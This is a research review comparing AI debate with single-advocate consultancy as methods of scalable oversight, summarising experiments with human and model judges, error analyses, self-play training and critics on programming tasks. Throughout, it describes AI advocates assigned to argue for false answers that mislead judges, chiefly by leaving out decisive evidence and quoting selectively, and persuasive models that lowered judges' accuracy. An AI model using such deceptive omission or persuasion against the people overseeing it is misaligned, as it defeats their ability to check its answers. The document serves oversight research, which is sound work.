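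The small net change in consultancy hides a lot of movement. The paper's percentages are detailed enough to recover how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Format | Judges right at first | Of these, wrong at the end | Judges wrong at first | Of these, right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 275 | 85 (31%) | 173 | 79 (46%) |
| Debate | 283 | 43 (15%) | 165 | 74 (45%) |

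Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from halving the share of judges who started out correct but ended up wrong. It corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did.

When a consultant contradicted a judge, the judge adopted the consultant's answer 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. Accuracy still didn't rise, because more judges started with the right answer than with the wrong one. Also, in 14 of the 135 sessions where the consultant and the judge were both right, the judge distrusted the consultant and switched to the wrong answer.

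This suggests a rough way to work out when an advocate does harm. Let *b* be the share of judges who start out right, *l* the share of those who lose the right answer, and *g* the share of mistaken judges who gain it. Then

final accuracy = *b*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *b*)*g*,

and the advocate does harm whenever *b* is above *g*/(*g* + *l*). With the rates in the table, the break-even point is about 60% for consultancy and 75% for debate. Judges who started at 50% would end at 57% after consultancy and 65% after debate. Judges who started at 80% would end at 64% and 77%, worse off either way, though much less so with an opponent present. Better-informed judges should be harder to mislead, so the true break-even points are probably higher than this. But the formula does explain how the same sort of advocate can help a judge who is guessing and hurt one who isn't.

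Consultancy produced 164 changes of mind, with a net loss of only six right answers, which is well within chance. The clearest sign of harm was among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. Of these judges, 52 lost a right answer and 35 gained one, and a simple paired test on those numbers gives *p* of about 0.07. Sceptical judges improved from 59% to 64% in consultancy. They were also harder to mislead. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 61% of sceptics kept their answer, compared with 39% of mainstream judges. A general distrust of official-sounding information may have protected the sceptics, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

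Carro and colleagues used a similar before-and-after design to ask people about obscure scientific developments, but each person judged only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (*p* = 0.028). After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which means about two fewer people answered correctly.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because that group happened to start well below chance. Random guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Two other groups in the same experiment also read debates, then discussed them with other judges. After the reading but before the discussion, one group's accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other's from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was significant alone. Pooling the three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of debate's effect on these judges.

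### Models with more to lose

Carro and colleagues gave the same material to language models, which had much more knowledge of the subjects than the people did. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 84.4% of the time before hearing a consultant and 76.6% afterwards (*p* = 0.041). This is direct evidence that a persuasive advocate can be worse than no help, because the judge abandoned some correct answers after hearing the consultant, a stronger model from the same developer.

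Adding an opponent didn't clearly fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in debate, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068). GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044), while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. The three small open models all got worse, most sharply Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance.

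GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with almost the same accuracy, but one became more accurate and the other less, so a high baseline makes harm possible but not certain. The outcome depends on how well the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one. Just because debate helped people or another model doesn't mean it will help a given model judge.

### Paid persuaders and a quiz

The largest human test of lone advocates comes from a persuasion paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. In the first study, 180 people took the quiz alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader during it, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the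 right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

This setup resembles consultancy with nothing hidden, except that the same partner could be honest on one question and dishonest on the next. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. A follow-up study used the model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so the right baseline for its results is its own group of solo quiz takers.

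| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader pushes right answer | Persuader pushes wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Human persuaders did exactly as much good as harm. Claude left quiz takers about 1.5 points worse off on average, a loss too small to distinguish from zero, and DeepSeek left them 4.6 points worse off. Claude won more agreement than the humans did, especially when arguing for the wrong answer, where its lead was 10.3 points, compared with 3.5 points for the right answer.

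Liu and colleagues also found signs that quiz takers were learning how far to trust their partner. Agreement with Claude began about 13 points above agreement with human persuaders and fell by roughly a point per question. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer, so people were becoming more discerning as well as warier. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, agreement with Claude on later questions was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders, agreement barely changed after similar resistance, from 60.0% to 59.1%, which suggests that the gap with Claude didn't arise just because some people are harder to persuade in general.

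## Can questioning one advocate replace an opponent?

People who rely on a single expert can protect themselves by asking questions. A judge in a consultancy can ask for the evidence against the consultant's answer, follow up on anything odd, and withhold agreement until the replies are good enough. If that worked, a second advocate would be unnecessary.

Questioning one advocate can replace an opponent only if the judge knows what evidence would settle the question, can get the consultant to produce it, and can tell an evasive reply from an honest "there isn't any". These conditions often hold in everyday life. For example, someone buying a used car knows to ask for the service history, knows that most cars have one, and has reason to be suspicious if the seller changes the subject.

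### Asking for evidence that only the consultant can see

A judge who hasn't read the story usually doesn't know what to ask for. In the session about Pashkov, the passage where he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car settles the question, but nothing the judge had heard suggested asking about a car. The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant quoted from both ends, but the passage about the car comes about halfway through.

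The consultant also decides how fully to answer. When the judge asked for a fuller summary, the consultant listed the main events in order but went straight from the hotel where Pashkov met the Cubans to the hospital. The summary included a genuine quotation that begins fewer than 30 words after the sentence about the invoice. Whether or not the consultant chose that starting point on purpose, the reply was cooperative but left out the invoice sentence, which was decisive.

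A judge who asks a consultant directly about contrary evidence may still not learn why the consultant mentioned none. The answer helps the judge tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one only if the two would answer differently, and both can say that the story contains no contrary evidence.

Questions also show the consultant what is worrying the judge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the consultant could see the judge's current probabilities after every turn as well, and so could tell which replies were working.

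Finally, a reply can persuade the judge even when it has little bearing on the question. The researchers also ran the Pashkov question with GPT-4 as an honest consultant. The judge asked it to argue the other side, then to give more evidence of Pashkov's own plans. GPT-4 quoted several passages about a scheme to bring a writer to Stockholm but never mentioned the invoice. After three turns, the judge was 99% confident in the correct answer. The judge relied mostly on evidence that Pashkov had some plan of his own, which a dishonest consultant could have quoted too.

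### What went wrong in the failed consultancies

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer, and labelled the causes of the mistakes. The table lists the main causes for consultancy. The columns add up to more than 100% because one mistake can have several causes. A dash means the team didn't use that category.

| Cause of the wrong judgement | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
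|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% |
| Judge went along with a dishonest consultant who gave no plausible evidence | – | 14% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 3% |
| Judge overlooked something in the transcript | 20% | 11% |
| Honest consultant used evidence poorly | 20% | 13% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | – |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | – |
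| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 8% | 4% |

The first column covers about 25 sessions, so 52% is 13 of them, and the second covers about 100. In both experiments, missing evidence was by far the most common problem, ahead of gullibility and inattention. Telling judges to be more sceptical would therefore address only a small part of the problem. These judges were often sceptical already, and asked for contrary evidence but didn't get it.

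The labels may overstate how much questioning was to blame. The people assigning them knew the right answer and could look up the passage that proved it, so almost any successful deception would look to them like a failure to extract evidence. The 74% also combines two kinds of session, and in one the human judge only read a finished transcript in which GPT-4 Turbo had asked the questions.

Questions could fix some of the failures in the table. If half the consultants in the 2023 experiment were honest, judges wrongly rejected about six of them, and honest consultants had used their evidence poorly in about five of the 25 failed sessions. An honest consultant who has picked weak quotations will supply better ones if asked. Questioning is least useful against the dishonest consultants, who account for most of the errors.

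### A session in which questioning worked

Michael and colleagues also published a consultancy in which a persistent judge got the truth out of a dishonest consultant. The story, "Muck Man", is about "changelings", people whom doctors have physically altered to live on other planets. The question was what the main benefit of becoming a changeling seemed to be. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

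The consultant's first turn included the fragment "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked for the rest and asked whether the advantages might involve work. The consultant conceded that the main character becomes a changeling partly to shorten his sentence, but called that secondary. Over the next few turns, the consultant described people with arms modified for gliding and others who could jump like grasshoppers. By the fifth turn, the judge was 75% confident in the wrong answer.

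The judge kept asking who actually went to these planets. The consultant quoted a law that let convicts work off five years of their sentence with each year as a changeling. The software showed where each quotation appeared in the story, so the judge could see that about 20 words were missing between the fragment about advantages and this later passage. The judge asked for those words.

The consultant sent two pieces, "Unfortunately for planetary development companies" and "High pay lured few". The numbers showed that a few words were still missing between them. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell to 40%, and the judge demanded the complete passage. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The full passage made it plain that the benefit was something that appealed to prisoners, and the judge moved to 90% for the correct answer. The consultant made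 one more attempt, which changed nothing.

The consultant's evasion was visible because the fragment and the law were close together, the judge could specify exactly which words the consultant should produce, and the software verified whatever the consultant quoted. The consultant couldn't claim the gap was empty or fill it with invented text. The judge only had to notice that words were missing, without guessing what they were.

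The judge in this transcript reached the right answer after nine turns from the consultant, compared with an average of four turns in human consultancies. Stopping after four or five would have led to the wrong answer. Even with the penalty for extra rounds, the judge scored about −0.6, better than the average for human debate. But the researchers picked this transcript because it was interesting, and they describe its outcome as atypical.

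The same method might have helped the judge in the Pashkov session. The sentence about the invoice came just before a passage the consultant had quoted, so a request for the preceding lines would have revealed it. But the judge had no particular reason to expand that quotation rather than any other, and each request used up part of a limited allowance.

### Human questions, model questions and more rounds

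Khan and colleagues compared fixed sessions, in which people judged a finished transcript, with interactive ones, in which they could comment or ask questions between rounds. The fixed debates included no questions, yet human judges were equally accurate with both versions. This surprised the researchers, because questions let judges direct the debaters towards whatever the judges were least sure about. The opponent may already have been challenging claims more effectively than the judge's questions could, because a debater who has read the story knows which claim is weak and which passage shows it.

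The comparison for consultancy is less direct because it was between two questioners. GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions in the fixed sessions, and the human judge asked them in the interactive ones. Judges were right 78% of the time across both, with no significant difference between the two versions.

The *p*-values for debate's lead over consultancy, 0.001 in fixed sessions and 0.048 in interactive ones, allow a rough estimate of consultancy's accuracy in each. There were about 240 judgements in each condition, and debate was equally accurate in both types of session. If the researchers used an ordinary comparison of proportions, debate led by about 11 points in fixed sessions and 7 in interactive ones. Consultancy would then have been roughly 77% accurate with GPT-4 Turbo's questions and 81% accurate with the judge's own. Human questions may have helped a little, though the four-point difference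 could easily be chance, and consultancy was still less accurate than debate.

When GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions in debates, accuracy fell for every model judge tested. In a replication described in the forum post *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, interactive debate was also less accurate than plain debate, by 7.5%. The replication's consultancy results depended almost entirely on whether the consultant was assigned the correct answer. Judges did better with a correct consultant than when they read the text themselves, and worse with an incorrect one than with no help.

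Model judges in consultancy became more accurate with more rounds. Khan and colleagues tested this on 400 questions, in sessions of up to six rounds with GPT-4 Turbo as the advocate. In debate, extra rounds did not improve accuracy, and a weak judge such as GPT-3.5 Turbo became markedly less accurate after the second round.

Both correct and incorrect consultants became less persuasive in the longer sessions, but the incorrect ones must have lost more credibility, because accuracy rose. If the judge had only grown more suspicious, becoming ten points less likely to believe any consultant, the extra correct answers rejected would have cancelled out the extra incorrect ones caught.

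Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant said, but they didn't test this explanation. Alternatively, dishonest consultants may have run out of good quotations sooner than honest ones, since a false answer usually has fewer to support it. In that case a longer session would help even if the questions were poor, because the consultant would have to produce something new each round.

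### Questioning an assistant with no side to defend

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results on what people can learn by questioning one model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) chose questions on which an AI assistant would know more than the participants but still make frequent mistakes. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about the QuALITY stories, and participants had five minutes to read and answer, which was not enough to finish a story. Every question had four options, and participants could ask the assistant anything.

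| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people questioning it | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People working with the assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it. The samples were small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per task. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each of the two task groups who did far better than the others without help, because these people didn't lack the knowledge or skill that the assistant was supposed to supply.

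Participants developed several ways of checking the assistant's claims. On the exam questions, they found it useful to ask whether each option was true or false separately, resetting the conversation in between. The assistant then had no memory of its earlier answers, so a mistake was more likely to show up as an inconsistency. They also asked for individual facts and definitions before asking for an answer, to avoid being persuaded by a confident wrong one. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word they could search for.

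These methods work much less well against a consultant. The assistant in this experiment made mistakes, but nobody had told it to defend a wrong answer, so asking it about each option could reveal which one best fit its information. A consultant will support its assigned answer every time. Participants could also search the story themselves, which a judge in a hidden-passage task can't do.

The researchers also showed them the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. A supervisor of a more capable system would lack this advantage too. It probably made little difference to the scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the session.

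Questioning didn't remove the risk of confident error. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, because they knew too little about the subject to check them. On the exam questions, group answers given with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were right only 81% of the time.

### Catching inventions and catching omissions

Questioning works when the judge can compare the replies with each other or with something the advocate doesn't control. In "Muck Man" the judge could check the replies against the numbering of the quotations. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people could check them against the text of the story, and the resets let people compare separate replies from the same assistant.

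Comparing replies mainly helps a judge catch made-up claims. Suppose a consultant makes up a reason for Pashkov's sale of the ammunition. If the judge could put the same question to a second copy of the consultant that hadn't seen the first reply, the copy might make up a different reason, and the judge would notice the conflict. But if both copies leave out the stolen car, their accounts can still agree. Omissions like this were the most common cause of failure in both error analyses.

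To find an omission, the judge needs some way to make the consultant talk about material that the consultant would rather avoid. The participants in the 2023 experiment worked out several:

- Ask the consultant to expand particular quotations, by position, including some chosen at random.
- Ask for evidence against the other answer, since "it's not in the story" is then a weaker excuse.
- Describe how the other answer might be true and have the consultant try to disprove it.

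The last of these can also help with honest consultants, because it makes them look harder for useful evidence. Michael and colleagues collected these suggestions from feedback sessions and didn't test them separately.

Skill at questioning may have mattered more against GPT-4 than against people. In a statistical model of all the sessions, the differences in accuracy due to individual judges' ability in a particular format had a variance of 2.8 for GPT-4 consultancy and 0.3 for human consultancy. Perhaps some judges found questions that GPT-4 handled badly, while no one found an equally good method for human consultants. This evidence is weak because there were only 76 GPT-4 consultancies, spread across the judges.

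More recent models are better at holding a position. In the 2025 persuasion experiments by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers could reply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek v3, and on average they did no better than people who took the quiz alone. The experiments didn't test people who read the same arguments without being able to reply, so the conversation may still have protected the quiz takers somewhat, though not enough to make the persuader useful.

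Asking for random passages has the attraction that the consultant can't steer the choice, but a judge would need luck to find a single hidden fact. Let *f* be the share of the story that the judge gets to see and *k* the number of separate passages that would each expose the false answer. If the passages are short and the judge's requests fall at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

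Judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story in human consultancies. If a story had one decisive passage, a judge who requested that much text at random would find it about 6% of the time. If it had ten, the judge would find at least one 45% of the time. Some mathematical proofs spread the signs of a false claim so widely that a few random questions can catch a lone prover, but in an ordinary story the only sign may be a single sentence, such as one about an invoice, and an opponent who has read the story already knows where it is.

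## What the second advocate adds: a rival case or a rebuttal

An opponent who knows where the decisive sentence is can help the judge by quoting it, without answering anything the other advocate has written. Debate also lets the opponent attack the other advocate's claims. The original hope for debate was that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and that hope depends on such attacks. If most of debate's advantage comes from the judge hearing two independent cases, we have learned little from the experiments so far about whether debaters can expose each other's lies.

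### Three effects of an opponent

Suppose a judge scores each case for how convincing it is, and believes a lone consultant whenever the score is above 0. The case for the true answer scores 2.0 and the case for the false answer scores 1.2. The judge believes the consultant either way, so accuracy in consultancy is 50% if the consultant is equally likely to argue for either answer. If the judge instead scores both cases and picks the higher, accuracy is 100%, even though the cases are the same and the judge reads them no better. A suspicious judge who subtracts three points from every score would disbelieve both consultants, and would also go from 50% to 100% by comparing. Comparing helps both judges because a general tendency to believe or disbelieve shifts both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher.

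Raising the bar from 0 to 1.6 would fix this question without a second advocate, but it might not fix the next one. If the next story contains less evidence, the true case might score 0.9 and the false one 0.3, and a bar of 1.6 would reject both. No single bar gets more than 75% right across the two questions, while comparing the two cases gets both questions right.

A judge who reads the two cases side by side can do more than compare scores, because evidence from one case can change the meaning of evidence from the other. Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States looks much weaker next to the passage where he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. A second consultant could have supplied that passage without seeing the first case, since it is the best evidence for the true answer.

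Rebuttal requires that the advocates can respond to each other's arguments. When one advocate says the marks on Maren's wrist are burns from the lamp, the other can answer with the medical notice about where the fever first shows. The notice might not have seemed worth quoting before anyone mentioned burns.

### Measuring each effect

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael separated these effects in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They tested model advocates and a model judge on 433 hard QuALITY questions, with the story hidden from the judge. Their debates had two turns. Both debaters opened without seeing each other's speech, then each wrote a second speech after reading both openings. The researchers compared debate with three kinds of consultancy:

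- In single consultancy, the judge reads two speeches from one consultant and asks no questions.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultancy for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

Ensembled consultancy therefore adds only a second score. Double consultancy lets the judge weigh the rival cases together, and debate also lets the advocates rebut each other.

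GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, agreed with the consultant 72% of the time even before Arnesen and colleagues had trained any consultant to persuade it. A judge this gullible would have made single consultancy look bad whatever the format's own merits, so they fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier experiments with human judges, using the human judges' verdicts and confidence as labels. Roughly a tenth of those verdicts were wrong, but the training still made the judge more accurate and less overconfident. For consultancy, the researchers also instructed the judge to "reason from absence", rejecting the consultant's answer if someone defending a correct answer would have had better arguments.

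The advocates were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned to imitate human and GPT-4 Turbo advocates. The researchers then used a version of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of its own outputs to make the better one more likely. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each one and scored the speech by the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the different endings if there were several. If the two scores were *C*₁ and *C*₂, the target for training was

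probability of preferring speech 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−7(*C*₁ − *C*₂))).

If one speech left the judge 80% confident in the speaker's answer and the other left the judge 60% confident, the training target was about an 80% probability of preferring the first speech. The standard method would have treated the first speech as better, however small the difference. Consultants were trained in a similar way but without an opponent, and the difference in confidence was multiplied by 10 instead of the 7 used for debaters. The reward never depended on which answer was correct, so any gain in the judge's accuracy was a by-product of learning to win.

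The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all stages of this training. The easier questions are the 66% on which the debating model, before preference training, chose to argue for the correct answer.

| Format | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
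| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points. The second score accounts for four of those points, and reading the cases together accounts for another three. The remaining two reflect rebuttal and everything else that differed between debate and double consultancy, and nearly all of that gain came from the harder questions.

The second score helped even though the researchers had trained the judge not to lean towards consultants. A textbook model of noisy comparisons suggests why. Suppose the scores for true and false cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, and that the judge sets the best possible bar. Then

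accuracy with one case = Φ(*d*/2), and accuracy comparing two = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve lying below *x* standard deviations above its centre. Accuracy of 68% with one case implies that *d* is about 0.94, which predicts 75% with two independent scores. The actual figure was 72%, perhaps because some questions have both a weak true case and a strong false one. So two noisy readings are enough to explain the whole gain from ensembling, without any interaction between the advocates.

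### Two points left for rebuttal

Even the last two points may have little to do with rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can respond to the other. Judges were as accurate with these as with two-turn debates.

A one-turn debate and a one-turn double consultancy also look the same to the judge, who reads two independent speeches in both. The advocates differ only in their training. Debaters were rewarded by a judge who also read an opponent's speech, while consultants were rewarded by a judge who read theirs alone. At the start of preference training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway on, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant against all but the last consultant. Training against an opponent therefore produced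 more useful speeches even when no rebuttal was possible, and this effect could explain some or all of the two-point gap.

The two-turn training results fit this. Debate became four points more accurate between the start and end of preference training (*p* < 10⁻⁶), while consultancy showed no trend. Over training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' change was barely significant. By the end, 98% of the quoted text in the consultants' second speeches had already appeared in their first.

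The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Its ranking correlated with the trained judge's at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned partly what worked on one particular judge. An unsupported claim may work well alone but fail next to a speech full of quotations, which would explain why an opponent discourages such claims.

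The debaters did write what looked like rebuttals. In one published transcript, about why a family in a story is travelling together, one debater wrote that the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation of Grampa's words", and the other wrote that the first's was "based on a misinterpretation of Reba's words". When both sides make the same kind of accusation, the judge has no reason to prefer either. The result is good evidence that rebuttal added little here, but because the debaters were small models, it is weak evidence about what a skilled debater could do with rebuttal.

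### When the arguments did not help

Two earlier experiments with people also found no benefit from debate on QuALITY questions. In one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for an answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and five times as much if the answer was false. The judges were 194 online workers who had the whole story on screen for 90 seconds. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts chosen for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well.

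About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with only the story, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments, so adding the arguments brought no further improvement. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, at least after being misled a few times.

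The two arguments didn't respond to each other, and Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need counter-arguments to work. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by paying new writers to attack the existing arguments. The researchers kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain, and after the first round of the experiment the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining when a judge was less than 75% sure.

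| Judges saw the story, the excerpts and… | Correct, original bonuses | Wrong, original bonuses | Correct, abstaining encouraged | Wrong, abstaining encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
| arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 64.7% | 13.3% |

None of these differences between judges with and without arguments was significant. With the original bonuses, judges were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments alone, so the counter-arguments barely changed their accuracy.

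The judges got no measurable benefit from the counter-arguments, even though the writers had followed their instructions and produced competent rebuttals. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect ones clearly responded to the opposing argument. Raters gave them average scores above 7 out of 10.

These experiments are weaker evidence against debate than their titles suggest. Neither included a lone advocate, so they don't test whether adding an opponent improves on consultancy. In the two-turn experiment, even the judges who saw no arguments had excerpts chosen to support each answer, so they already had the evidence from two rival cases and the arguments only added an interpretation of it.

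Khan and colleagues found something similar with a GPT-4 Turbo judge. In both consultancy and debate, it was more accurate when the advocates could only quote the story than when they could also argue. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because they wanted a natural setting for human readers. Arguments seem to help the advocate of a false answer more, since that advocate has more evidence to explain away.

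Parrish and colleagues suspected that some of the questions were the problem. A question about a story's mood can have two defensible answers, so that neither side has a decisive fact to cite. Arnesen and colleagues report that Michael and colleagues attributed their more favourable result to longer debates, judges who could ask questions, and judges who couldn't read the story.

Hiding the story is probably the most important of these changes, because judges who can search the text for five minutes don't depend much on what an advocate shows them. Interaction is a weaker explanation, since human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did equally well in debates with and without it. Debate length is also a doubtful explanation, at least for model judges.

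### Do more rounds help?

If much of the second advocate's value came from rebuttal, judges should improve once the debaters start answering each other. In the longer debates run by Khan and colleagues, model judges did best after one or two rounds. The researchers had chosen three for their main experiments so that a debater could criticize the opponent in the second and defend against criticism in the third. They infer that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive to model judges as the debate continues. Arnesen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues also saw no gain from extra rounds.

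The order in which debaters speak can also bias the judge. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time in every round, because their earlier work had found that a judge may favour whoever speaks second. The debater who speaks last may seem to have won only because the opponent has not yet replied.

There is some evidence that people make better use of rebuttals. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of the roughly 24 human debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer:

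| Cause of the wrong judgement | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|
| Honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% |

In a third of the failures, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so no debater could answer the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in these cases. That seems sensible, but the table covers only failures. If judges also stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got right, stopping early wouldn't explain the mistakes.

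The largest category concerns missing evidence, which could have appeared in an independent case just as well as in a rebuttal. The experiment didn't include double consultancy, so we can't tell how much of human debate's ten-point advantage came from having a second case and how much came from rebuttal. That comparison would have been especially useful here because the debaters were the most skilled anyone has used in this line of work, which made this experiment the most likely to show a benefit from rebuttal.

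### A critic who examines the answer

The answer to a story question is usually one line, so an opponent has little to attack except the other side's argument. But a critic of a computer program can point to the exact place where it goes wrong. Elasky and colleagues tested such critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which the judge could see in full. A strong model wrote a solution and defended it. In debate, a second copy of the model read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

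The judge's score was its macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.41, because it would score zero on the incorrect ones. Macro-F1 matters here because a one-sided defence tends to make judges approve more solutions, both correct and incorrect.

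The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had done some of its own checking. The gains in the table are in percentage points of macro-F1.

| Advocates and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
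| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic made a large difference in three pairings and none in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain on programming problems fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because consultancy did better, but it remained clearly significant. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it reduced how often the judge approved wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones.

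In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case where the judge checked a criticism. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from attaching all the other nodes directly to the root. The proposed program only ruled out totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

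In a second case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule and would have printed 4, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection. Although it could inspect the program, it treated the dispute as two conflicting accounts to reconcile.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge had been with the solution alone, so even a careful judge would have had little to gain from it.

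The judge's checking may also have contributed little. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so copying the critic's verdict every time would have worked about as well. Checking should matter more when the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to say what they thought, and their mistakes were mostly failures to spot an error. The experiment therefore shows that weak judges can use a helpful critic, but not whether they can resist a misleading one.

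Replies after the critic's opening message added nothing measurable. When the judge saw only the solution and that message, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from that in the full debate, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts were the same. The opening message already responded to the proposed solution, so the result counts against long exchanges but is some of the better evidence that direct criticism works.

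Using two independent consultants closed most of the gap with debate in the story experiment, but didn't close it on the programming problems. The story experiment assigned its two consultants opposite answers, so one of them always brought evidence against the false answer. On a programming problem, a second consultant defending a separate solution may never mention the flaw in the first solution.

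Elasky and colleagues leave open whether later rounds would help in training, where debaters could learn to use them better. Rebuttal is much more powerful in the theory of interactive proofs, but that theory assumes debaters find the right point to attack.

### Letting the advocates change their minds

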